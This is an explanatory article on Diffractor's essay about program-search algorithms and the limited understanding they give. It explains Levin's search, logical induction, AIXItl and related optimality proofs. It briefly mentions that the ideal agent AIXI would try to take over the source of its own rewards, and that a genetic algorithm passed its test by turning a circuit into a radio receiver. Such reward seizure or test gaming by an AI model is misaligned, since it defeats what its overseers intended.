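# Diffractor's "Program Search and Incomplete Understanding": what an algorithm that searches all programs leaves unexplained

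## What does the post argue?

"Program Search and Incomplete Understanding" is a short essay about artificial intelligence (AI) research, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 29 April 2018 by an author who writes as Diffractor. It discusses algorithms that try to solve a problem by searching through every possible computer program and using the ones that do best. Diffractor argues that users can have a proof that such an algorithm is optimal and still not know how it solves the problem. "Optimal" here means that, given enough time, the algorithm does about as well as any rival in some stated class.

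Diffractor is Alexander Appel, according to *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), a guide to a theory of learning that Appel later developed with Vanessa Kosoy. The 2018 essay takes about four minutes to read and contains no new theorem or experiment. Diffractor labelled it "crystallizing a pattern", meaning an observation about how research tends to go. By May 2025 it had 33 points and one comment, from a reader who thanked Diffractor for distinguishing kinds of understanding that the reader had not clearly told apart before.

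A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed and finite table of rules. Some Turing machine can compute whatever an ordinary program can, so searching through all Turing machines amounts to searching through all programs. Such a search is possible because each machine has a finite description, which means they can all be listed one after another.

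An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ grow much faster. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Diffractor's running example of a hard problem is 3SAT, where the task is to find true/false values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ attempts for *n* variables, and in 2018 nobody knew a polynomial-time method that works on every instance.

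A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can correctly tell whether any given program will ever stop. No real computer can do this, no matter how fast it is. *Paradox*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, explains that there are many problems no computer can solve, however much time and memory it has.

### Five stages from idea to implementation

Diffractor places program search within a series of stages that work on a foundational AI problem tends to go through, though researchers may skip some.

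The series begins with a philosophical solution, such as the early work on timeless decision theory, which proposed that an agent should decide as if it were fixing the output of its reasoning procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The skill needed at this stage is finding holes in an idea, and much of the thinking is too loose to put into mathematics. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on the same style of research, illustrates this looseness with a story about a programmer who wants a chess program that picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". The programmer writes the code that displays the board and accepts moves, uses random numbers for goodness as a stopgap, and then cannot write the last module because nobody ever specified what makes one move better than another. The programmer had a symbol for goodness but was confused about what it stood for.

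The next stage is to find a solution that would work with infinite computing power. This stage is complete when some algorithm solves the problem with the help of a halting oracle or a reflective oracle, a related device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Diffractor's example is the original invention of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's specification of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It predicts using Solomonoff induction, which Diffractor and Vanessa later noted in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* requires a halting oracle to run.

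The second stage requires skill at translating philosophy into mathematics. Diffractor considers this skill extremely important and notes that no official training for it exists. Formulating an idea exactly tends to expose small holes that philosophical thought would have missed, although once found they can generally be explained in intuitive terms. AIXI is a good example. *Unbounded analysis* treats its publication as a turning point because Hutter had specified the agent completely. Critics could show that such an agent would try to take over the source of its own rewards, and nobody could reply that they had meant something different.

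At the third stage, the solution needs a finite but absurdly large amount of computing power. Diffractor's examples are logical induction (a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them), brute-force approaches to 3SAT, and a go program that builds a game tree 50 moves deep. A go board has 361 points, so there are roughly 10¹²⁶ ways to place the first fifty stones in turn. Diffractor thinks that reducing the computing power needed from infinite to merely enormous is generally easier than turning the idea into an algorithm in the first place.

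The fourth stage is a polynomial-time solution, such as an algorithm that handles the 3SAT instances found in practice. Diffractor suspects that this stage takes the most technical mathematics. The researcher has to characterise the patterns that an algorithm can exploit and the features that make an instance hard. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, is most useful here. There is generally no proof that the resulting algorithm is the best polynomial-time one, and Diffractor expects enough further improvements to keep a small subfield busy for a while.

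The last stage is a practical solution, with a running time that grows as *n*² or *n*³, or as *n* or *n* log *n* when the data set is very large. For a million items, *n*³ is 10¹⁸ steps and *n* log *n* is about 20 million. This stage largely continues the previous one, except that researchers more often settle for an answer that is probably and approximately right. For example, Diffractor mentions that a nearly optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up, takes less time to build than an optimal one.

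The five stages fit some problems better than others. 3SAT had an exact statement from the start, so it needed no philosophical stage, and its brute-force solution is obvious to anyone who understands the question. In decision theory, most of the work is in the first two stages. Diffractor offers the stages as a rough pattern, and the later argument does not require every problem to pass through all five.

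### Program search as a special case of the third stage

The new category falls roughly at the third stage. Diffractor defines a program search algorithm as one that runs through every Turing machine to get "good provable asymptotic properties". Asymptotic properties are those that hold in the long run, once constant factors and early losses no longer matter. Diffractor singles out this class because optimality is very hard to prove, and searching over all programs is one of the few ways to prove it.

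Diffractor gives five examples: Levin's universal search, logical induction, policy selection, AIXItl (a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run) and a universal estimator for the results of long computations. Levin's is the simplest. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes it as testing programs in phases, doubling each program's time allowance with each phase, until one solves the task.

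Many third-stage algorithms fall outside the class. It is easy to see why brute force works on 3SAT, because it tries every combination of true and false and so cannot miss one that satisfies the conditions. The go tree is just as easy to understand. Both are hopelessly slow, but they are explicit algorithms, meaning that their own steps contain the method for solving the problem. The steps of Levin's search applied to 3SAT instead contain a procedure for trying out other programs, and any insight about 3SAT is inside one of those programs.

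Diffractor has two complaints about program search. The first is that it takes far too long, unless the space of programs has a structure that permits a better search than going down the list, as Diffractor says the space of neural networks does. Without further insights, a program search will not work in practice.

The other complaint, which is more central to the argument, is that program search algorithms are "secretly blackbox algorithms", because they leave the real work to some Turing machine of unknown properties. If there is a polynomial-time method that does well on practical 3SAT instances, some of these searches would probably find it eventually. Their users would then have good answers without knowing what the successful program was doing or whether it might fail on rare but important cases. They would also have skipped what Diffractor considers the hard part, devising heuristics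 for the tractable instances of an intractable problem. The post contrasts this with survey propagation, a 3SAT algorithm in which conditions and variables exchange numerical messages about which values are likely to work. Its designers had to learn something about the structure of 3SAT, which nobody needs to do to run Levin's search on the problem.

Diffractor gives program search some credit. Anyone who has written down a program search has found a scoring measure, which is a rule for judging whether one program does better than another on the problem. That can be a real advance on a vague problem, since the programmer with the "ideal goodness" of chess moves had no such rule.

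Diffractor compares the situation to having a verifier for an NP problem without a generator of solutions, to show how much is still missing. NP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time procedure, the verifier, can check a proposed solution. In 3SAT, for example, checking an assignment against a thousand conditions means looking up at most three thousand values, however long the assignment took to find. A verifier alone can solve the problem crudely, by trying candidates until one passes, and a program search does much the same with programs. The missing generator must therefore be a way of using knowledge of the problem to produce good candidates, rather than a mechanical list. The comparison is loose, as Diffractor acknowledges by writing "kind of like". A 3SAT verifier is never wrong about an assignment, while a scoring measure may reward a program that does not do what its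 users wanted.

Diffractor adds that understanding tends to get stuck here, because moving from a program search to an explicit algorithm almost certainly means giving up the optimality proof.

### The earlier case for algorithms that nobody can run

Diffractor's readers already knew the idea that impractical algorithms are worth studying. Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had defended it in *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015). MIRI works on the safety of machines more intelligent than people, and it chose its problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were much simpler, for example if computing power were vast and the goal very simple.

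Soares's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must be a hoax. He was right that it was a hoax, but he argued this partly on the grounds that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer could carry out that search, and IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Still, Soares argues that someone who had read Shannon could start writing a practical chess program, while someone who knew only what Poe knew could not.

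Soares expected a solution in principle to provide a set of concepts, and he says explicitly that the point is not to run the resulting algorithm. Deep Blue never computed a full game tree, but its designers needed the ideas of a game tree and of backtracking search. Probability theory likewise helps people who will never build a perfect Bayesian reasoner, because it lets them see where a system will succeed and under what conditions it could fail. Soares also mentions that DeepMind's founders counted Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, on reinforcement learning in principle, among four signs that the time was right to begin work on general AI. These cases make his expectation reasonable, but they and his other examples (Turing and Church on computation, Kolmogorov on probability) are all successes, and he doesn't count the in-principle solutions that led nowhere.

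Soares divides open problems in AI into those that researchers can solve in principle and want to solve in practice, and those that they cannot yet solve even by brute force. Diffractor's stages divide the problems more finely. The first two stages, and the step into the third, correspond roughly to the problems that Soares thought MIRI should work on, and the rest to the field's ordinary work. The stages also separate algorithms that are merely impractical from those that need an oracle, a distinction missing from the chess example. Shannon's search is merely impractical, because the rules of chess prevent endless games and so keep the search finite, while AIXI needs an oracle.

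Diffractor's more substantial addition is that some solutions in principle do not provide the concepts Soares hoped for. Shannon's program contains the game tree, which Deep Blue's designers could prune, but Levin's search contains nothing about 3SAT that a designer could prune or adapt. *Unbounded analysis* raises a similar worry when it warns against solutions that simplify away the confusing part of a problem. Its example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. The problem becomes trivial if the agent can simulate its successor exactly, but then the agent must be larger than anything it builds, and how it might reason about a successor as capable as itself remains unexplained. The essay recommends writing down what went missing as a new requirement, and continuing to ask whether one could write the code yet. A program search passes that last test because its code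 is definite, even though its users still do not understand the problem.

Soares had seen that brute-force methods treat their hypotheses as opaque, using each Turing machine's predictions without looking inside it. He objects to this when the goal concerns the contents of the world. A machine that is to make as much diamond as possible has to find and count the carbon atoms in its model of the future, which it cannot do if the model is opaque. He also suspected that a brute-force method with inspectable, multi-level models would be easier to scale down to a practical size than Solomonoff induction. But he writes that opaque hypotheses are not a problem when there is a well-defined score, because the algorithm can try many inputs and keep whatever scores highest.

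Soares and Diffractor seem to disagree about scored problems because they have different needs in mind. In that passage, Soares is asking what the algorithm needs in order to choose well, and a score is enough for that. Diffractor is asking what the researchers have learned, and they may learn nothing from a problem like 3SAT, where answers are easy to check. Elsewhere in the same piece, Soares gives a reason to side with Diffractor. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that mutates and selects candidate designs, to find a circuit that oscillates. One of the winning designs had turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio receiver and was amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. Soares argues that tests in a simulation without radio would never have revealed the problem, so people need to understand how a search works as well as how its results perform.

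## How do the five algorithms it cites work?

The five algorithms Diffractor cites all search through programs. Depending on the algorithm, those programs propose solutions to a puzzle, trade on a market, choose actions or estimate answers. The algorithms' guarantees also vary a good deal. Diffractor's one-sentence account of AIXItl does not match the original paper.

### Levin's universal search

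Levin's search applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as 3SAT. It runs all programs side by side on the same instance and gives each one a fixed share of the computing steps. For example, program *i* might get a share of 2⁻ⁱ, so that program 1 gets half of the steps, program 2 gets a quarter, and so on, with the shares adding up to one. The search checks each candidate solution that a program outputs and stops at the first one that passes.

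Program 10 gets one step in every 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so if it solves the instance in 1,000 steps, the search takes at most 1,024,000 steps, and fewer if another program finds a solution first. Checking takes extra time, which can simply be counted as steps of the program that proposed the candidate. For a 3SAT instance with 100 conditions, a check takes about 300 steps, so program 10 needs about 1,300 steps and the search takes at most about 1,331,200.

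In general, if program *i* takes *t* steps to find a solution and the check takes *c* steps, the search takes at most 2ⁱ × (*t* + *c*) steps. The factor 2ⁱ does not depend on the instance. So if some program solves every instance of size *n* in about *n*³ steps, and checking is no slower, the search time also grows as *n*³, even if nobody knows which program it is. This calculation leaves out the time spent switching between programs, which depends on the kind of machine. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, states the guarantee more cautiously, as a time that is minimal up to a polynomial.

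The constant factor makes the search useless in practice. Allocating steps by list position is especially wasteful, because a program 100 bits long has roughly 2¹⁰⁰ others ahead of it. Practical descriptions of the search therefore allocate steps by length, giving a program of *b* bits a share of 2⁻ᵇ. They also use a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most one. A 100-bit program then gets one step in every 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second will take about 40 million years to reach the solution. Each further bit doubles the time, and 100 bits is only about 12 characters of text.

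Because the search checks each answer, any answer it returns is correct, whatever program it came from. But if an instance has no solution, no candidate passes and the search runs forever. For yes-or-no questions, Kosoy points to a different construction by Barak, which works for some problems where a program's answer can be tested by running the same program on related questions.

### Logical induction

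Logical induction has no answers to check, because the statements it deals with are still unsettled. Ordinary probability theory is little help. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction* that, under its rules, anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain of every other truth of arithmetic, including the value of the 87,653rd digit of π. They wanted an algorithm that could be uncertain about such facts.

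Their algorithm treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The algorithm sets new prices every day, while a separate process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day *n*, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

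The logical induction algorithm searches over traders, which are programs that produce a strategy each day for buying and selling shares, in time polynomial in the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and it keeps gaining 50 cents a day. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

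To meet the criterion, the algorithm goes through a list of all pairs of a Turing machine and a polynomial. It runs each machine for the number of steps given by the polynomial, and ignores the machine if it doesn't output a valid strategy. Every polynomial-time trader appears in this list. The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could exceed a copy's budget. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* gets a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. On day *n* the algorithm combines the weighted trades of the first *n* traders into one large order. It looks for prices at which this order can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

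Such prices exist because the definition of a trader requires its orders to vary continuously with the prices. The difficult case is a sentence like "my price is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and switch abruptly to selling at 50, it would profit at every price. But a continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to many sentences at once, and the algorithm finds close enough prices by brute force, trying one list of fractions after another.

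Proving that the algorithm meets the criterion is then quite easy. The combined order can gain at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, so its total gains never reach $1. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too. The combined order would include a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, and the other copies could lose no more than $2 between them. The order's gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit.

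Diffractor writes that a trader's influence falls exponentially with its complexity and its largest debt so far. This follows from the weights. Once trader *k* could have been *d* dollars in debt, its copies with budgets up to *d* stop trading, and the weights of the remaining copies add up to 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁾.

The algorithm outputs a list of prices for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence approaches a limit and that these limits are logically consistent. If there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. There is no general way to compute how long to wait for good prices. If a program could compute how fast the prices of provable sentences approach $1, it could also decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do. The paper calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting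 but ultimately impractical".

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the algorithm, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also concede that the way it updates its beliefs "is not very transparent". This is close to Diffractor's complaint. Someone who wanted to know why a price had moved would have to examine a huge number of arbitrary programs.

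### Policy selection

Policy selection uses a logical inductor that has run only briefly to decide how to use one that has run longer. Abram Demski proposed it in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) for decision problems in which an agent can do worse by knowing more before it chooses.

One such problem is counterfactual mugging. Suppose a reliable predictor makes an offer that depends on a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. An agent that has already computed the digit and found it odd has nothing to gain by paying. Before computing it, the agent would assign each case a 50% probability and value a policy of paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing at $0.

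The algorithm therefore chooses its policy early. To act at stage *n*, it first runs a logical inductor to a much earlier stage *f*(*n*), such as log *n*, which is about stage 20 when *n* is a million. It uses the prices from that early stage to estimate the expected utility of each candidate policy, which is a program that takes the prices from stage *n* as input and outputs an action. It picks the policy with the highest estimate, except on occasional rounds when it picks at random to explore. It then runs the inductor to stage *n* and feeds the resulting prices to the policy, which outputs the action.

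The set of policies grows with *n*, so that every good policy is eventually in it. It has to grow slowly, because the highest of many inaccurate estimates is usually too high. If it grows slowly enough, traders in the early market can profit by betting against the overrated policies, which corrects the estimates. In the post, abramdemski argues that a suitable rate probably exists but does not work out what it is.

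The guarantee is also informal. The post argues that the algorithm converges to the right policy in several well-known problems, including counterfactual mugging, where it learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage *f*(*n*). The algorithm seems to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge, in which the agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge deliberately and 5 for staying put. If the agent crosses in order to explore, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. According to a proof sketch that the post describes as unchecked, the agent eventually proves to itself that crossing is always worthless, and from then on it crosses only when exploring.

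Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though he said it solves more problems at once than other tricks. A major weakness is the choice of *f*. If the early inductor stops too soon, its beliefs are nonsense, and if it runs too long, it computes the digit and the agent refuses to pay. The post gives no principle for finding a good stage in between. In a later comment, Martín Soto argued that no general principle is possible, because choosing the stage amounts to already knowing which information the agent should learn from and which it should ignore.

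Demski also wrote that it would be better if good policies had some structure that made them legible, "rather than just blindly choosing programs". Five months later, Diffractor made the same complaint about the whole class of program-search algorithms. The ending of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* adds that the agent is locked into its chosen policy, and that a more convincing solution would let it keep thinking about which policy to use.

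### AIXItl

AIXItl is a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length. Diffractor describes it as a brute-force implementation of Solomonoff induction, with a probability distribution made up of Turing machines that predict the incoming bits well. Hutter's original algorithm, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), instead uses programs that choose actions and estimate the reward that will follow. The algorithm follows a single program in each round instead of averaging over many, and it considers a program only if it can find a proof that the program's estimates are never too high.

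The user limits programs to *l* bits and *t* steps per round, and proofs to *m* bits. The algorithm first writes out every string of *m* bits and keeps those that are valid proofs about some program's estimates. It discards any program longer than *l*. In each round it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far, and each one outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. If a program runs out of time, its estimate counts as zero. The algorithm takes the action with the highest estimate, receives the next input, and starts the next round.

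Without the proofs, a very short program could win every round by outputting an enormous estimate and a random action. The proofs guarantee that each estimate is a lower bound on the program's expected reward, which is AIXI's weighted average over all computable environments. No program can calculate this average exactly, but programs can approach it from below, which is why provable lower bounds are available. A program with a valid proof may still do badly in the environment it faces.

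Hutter proves that the winning estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that fits within the three limits. Each round takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps, so a length limit of 100 bits again multiplies the time by about 10³⁰. Before the first round, the algorithm must also check 2ᵐ possible proofs, which typically takes far longer than all the rounds combined. Hutter points out that the result doesn't cover programs that act well but cannot justify their actions with high estimates. It also leaves out programs whose estimates are sound but have no proof, or only a very long one. Since a different program may win each round, one program may have to continue another's plan, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game.

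Diffractor's description is closer to a construction that Hutter considers first and then abandons, both in 2000 and in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the 2007 account that uses the name AIXItl. That construction does average over predictors, weighting each by 2 to the power of minus its length, and then plans by brute force. Hutter objects that the guarantee only compares it with other brute-force planners. In chess, it would beat any player that searches the game tree exhaustively in time *t*, but such players are very poor.

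The mistake does little harm to Diffractor's general argument, because AIXItl still leaves its decisions to a program that nobody has studied. But the program's properties are not all unknown, since one of them has been proved.

### The optimal polynomial-time estimator

Kosoy's algorithm estimates the answers to questions that are too hard to answer exactly in the time available. Kosoy gives the example of a bet on whether 7614829 is prime. Someone who only has time to check that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 might reasonably put the probability at a little over 20%, though the number is not prime (it equals 271 × 28,099). An estimator's error is the squared difference between its estimate and the true answer, averaged over the questions that are likely to come up. A polynomial-time estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably smaller error.

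The algorithm needs example questions with answers that are at least right on average. Such examples can be easy to produce even when the questions are hard to answer. For instance, someone can multiply two large primes and write down a digit of the smaller one, which would be hard to work out from the product alone.

If each program may run for *K* steps, the algorithm sets a length limit *l* of about log₂ *K* bits and generates *l*⁴ examples. It runs every program within the length limit on every example and keeps the program with the smallest average squared error. Then it runs that program on the actual question. When *K* is about a million, *l* is 20, so there are 160,000 examples and about two million programs. The total time is still polynomial in *K* because there are only about 2*K* programs.

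The large number of examples keeps a bad program from scoring best by luck. As *l* grows, the chance that any one program's average error is misleading by more than 1/*l* falls much faster than the number of programs rises. Any fixed program eventually fits within the limits, so in the long run the estimator does about as well as any polynomial-time program. Its estimates can still be far from the truth, because for some hard problems no efficient program can do better than answering "50%" every time.

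Diffractor, like Kosoy, describes the algorithm as a hybrid of Levin's search and an agnostic PAC learner, a learning method that aims to do nearly as well as the best rule in some class without assuming that any of the rules is correct. Diffractor cites the paper's Theorem 5.1, but the search described here is in Theorem 5.2; the numbering may have changed between versions. Theorem 5.1 covers a wider range of problems and doesn't involve a search. Its estimator receives the best short program as "advice", which Kosoy notes may take a lot of computation to find or even be impossible to compute.

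### What each algorithm checks

These differences affect how far a user can trust the result without understanding the program behind it. A correct 3SAT solution is correct even if a bizarre program found it. An accurate record on 160,000 examples is good evidence that answers to similar questions will be right, but it doesn't guarantee the next answer. Policy selection has less evidence because it may never have tried the policy it chooses, so it relies on an estimate from a market whose traders gained influence through earlier trades.

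| Algorithm | What it searches | How it scores candidates | What it verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's universal search | Programs that propose solutions | Whether a proposed solution passes the check | The answer |
| Logical induction | Polynomial-time traders | Gains and losses, given the theorems proved so far | Past performance only |
| Policy selection | Programs that turn later prices into actions | Expected utility according to early prices | Past performance only, and mainly that of the traders behind the estimate |
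| AIXItl | Programs of limited length that choose actions | The program's own estimate of its future reward | The program, but only that its estimates are never too high |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimator | Programs of limited length that estimate answers | Average squared error on examples | Past performance only |

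## Why can a program search be proved optimal when an explicit algorithm usually cannot?

Proving that an algorithm is optimal requires comparing it with every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. This is easy for a program search, because every algorithm can be written as a program and the search includes every program. For an explicit algorithm, it requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no program can solve the problem faster than a stated rate, and researchers have very few of these proofs.

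### The rival is already on the list

Levin's search runs all programs and gives each a fixed share of the computing steps. Any rival that solves the problem is one of those programs, so the search is slower than the rival by at most a constant factor, which an asymptotic comparison ignores. The argument for logical induction is similar, except that including a rival requires a tiny starting budget instead of causing a delay.

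Nothing in this proof depends on 3SAT. It works equally well for factoring numbers or scheduling trains, which is why it is so easy.

The guarantee even covers algorithms that nobody had invented when Leonid Levin published his search in 1973. In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic released the first algorithms that solve 3SAT in subexponential time. Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. For *n* variables, the algorithm's running time is roughly 2 to a power that grows slightly more slowly than *n*. The algorithm counts solutions, and a program can use such counts to find a solution by fixing one variable at a time and keeping the count above zero. That program was always among those Levin's search tries, so the search had been a subexponential algorithm for satisfiable instances of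 3SAT for 53 years without anyone knowing. The guarantee only compares the search with the best program, so people could not tell from it how fast the best program was, and they found out only by inventing an explicit algorithm.

### When an explicit algorithm is provably optimal

The designer of an explicit algorithm can't use this argument, because the algorithm runs only its own method. To prove it optimal, the designer has to rule out every faster program, including any that exploit an unnoticed pattern in the problem.

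For some simple problems, an explicit algorithm can be proved optimal. Finding the largest of *n* numbers takes at least *n* steps, because a program that skipped a number might have skipped the largest. Going through the list once while remembering the largest number so far is therefore optimal, up to a constant factor.

Sorting has a proven lower bound, but it holds only in a restricted model, where a program can get information about the items only by comparing two at a time. The program has to distinguish all *n*! possible orders of *n* items. Each comparison has two outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The program therefore needs at least log₂ *n*! comparisons in the worst case, which grows as *n* log *n*. For 1,000 items, the minimum is 8,530. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, never needs more than 8,977, so no other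 comparison method can beat its worst case by more than about 5%.

Programs outside the model can do better. A teacher with 1,000 exam papers marked from 0 to 100 can sort them into 101 piles, one for each mark, and then stack the piles in order. This takes 1,000 placements and no comparisons between papers.

Diffractor's claim that optimality proofs are almost certainly out of reach beyond program search is a little too strong, because explicit algorithms can be proved optimal when reading the input takes most of the time, or when the proof compares them with only some kinds of other algorithms. Neither exception helps much with a problem like 3SAT.

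### Two exponents that turned out to be wrong

Computer scientists have often assumed lower bounds that they could not prove. The textbook algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, takes about *n*² steps. The textbook algorithm for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points, takes about *n*³ steps. After decades of work produced only tiny improvements, many researchers adopted the hypotheses that the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible. They used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard, by showing that a faster algorithm for any of them would also give a faster one for 3SUM or APSP.

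In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which includes notes he wrote about two years earlier, Gasarch describes how weak the evidence for the 3SUM hypothesis was. He believed it partly because many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, and otherwise it was just his opinion. He had a better reason to think that 3SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, since such an algorithm would provide one for every problem in NP. A faster algorithm for 3SUM would have much narrower consequences, as Gasarch put the number of problems equivalent to 3SUM at only 15 to 20.

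Both hypotheses were false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, present algorithms that solve 3SUM in about *n*^1.9992 steps and APSP in about *n*^2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the method behind them. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Instead, Claude found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens (units of text) with no human input.

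The method speeds up the multiplication of two matrices, or tables of numbers, when only some entries of the product are needed. Suppose the first matrix has *N* rows and *D* columns, the second has *D* rows and *N* columns, and *D* is much smaller than *N*. The product has *N*² entries, of which at most *N*²/√*D* are needed. Each entry takes about *D* steps, so computing the needed entries one by one takes about *N*²√*D* steps, while computing the whole product takes at least *N*². Claude's method starts from an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller ones. It then skips every smaller multiplication that contributes nothing to a needed entry. The needed entries share most of the remaining multiplications, so the total falls to about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps. Researchers already knew how to convert 3SUM and APSP into problems of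 this kind, but they had mostly used the conversions as evidence that those problems were hard. The same conversions now work as parts of faster algorithms.

Both problems do have proven lower bounds in restricted models. For example, a program needs about *n*² tests to solve 3SUM if each test can only check whether a weighted sum of three of the numbers is positive, negative or zero. The new algorithm isn't restricted to such tests, just as the teacher isn't restricted to comparing papers. The restriction already seemed to matter, since earlier work had shown that about *n* log² *n* tests are enough if each can involve six numbers.

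For a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% less than *n*², and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constant factors as enormous, so the textbook algorithms are still the ones to use. But the result strongly supports Diffractor's point that the designer of an explicit algorithm can't tell whether it misses some important structure, because specialists had studied 3SUM for decades and still missed some. The optimal exponents remain unknown, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams say theirs can certainly be improved. Gasarch suggests a new conjecture that 3SUM can't be solved in fewer than about *n*^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" a faster algorithm.

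The history of the result also shows why an explicit method is valuable. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to skip unwanted entries in this way using other algebraic identities, without success. Once they had Claude's version, they could see which properties of Coppersmith's algorithm made it work. They simplified the argument, replaced one of its steps with conversions from the literature, and extended the method to answer queries about entries that the user has not chosen in advance. They could have tried to study a winning program from Levin's search in the same way, but that search favours short programs whether or not they are clear.

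The 3SAT algorithms released that month show that an explicit method can also be slow and hard to understand. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's fastest version tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store. The website that hosts Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it "Human understanding: some parts". But people could study the method, so their understanding improved quickly. About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

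These algorithms refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant *c* > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend replacing it with a weaker hypothesis from 1990. They show that this hypothesis rules out running times of 2 to the power *n*^0.99, or to any other fixed power of *n* below 1, and that it can support many of the same kinds of hardness argument. The weaker hypothesis is still an assumption, so it can't provide the missing optimality proof either.

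### Survey propagation

Diffractor's example of an explicit approach to 3SAT is survey propagation, which the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced in 2002. It works on random instances, in which each condition involves three variables chosen at random. A large random instance almost always has a solution with fewer than about 4.27 conditions per variable, and almost never has one with more. The hardest instances are close to this threshold.

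The idea came from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. In a simple model of a spin glass, each atom points up or down, and no arrangement suits every pair of interacting atoms. Physicists already had methods for calculating what the best arrangements look like, and they applied these methods to 3SAT by treating variables as atoms and conditions as interactions. The calculations indicated that the solutions just below the threshold form a huge number of separate clusters. You can move around within a cluster by changing a few variables at a time, but getting to another cluster requires changing a large number at once. Many variables are also frozen, meaning they have the same value in every solution in a cluster.

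This explains why simpler methods have trouble near the threshold. They may set one part of the formula to suit one cluster and another part to suit a different one, and the two parts then conflict. Survey propagation instead estimates how often each variable is frozen to true or to false across all the clusters.

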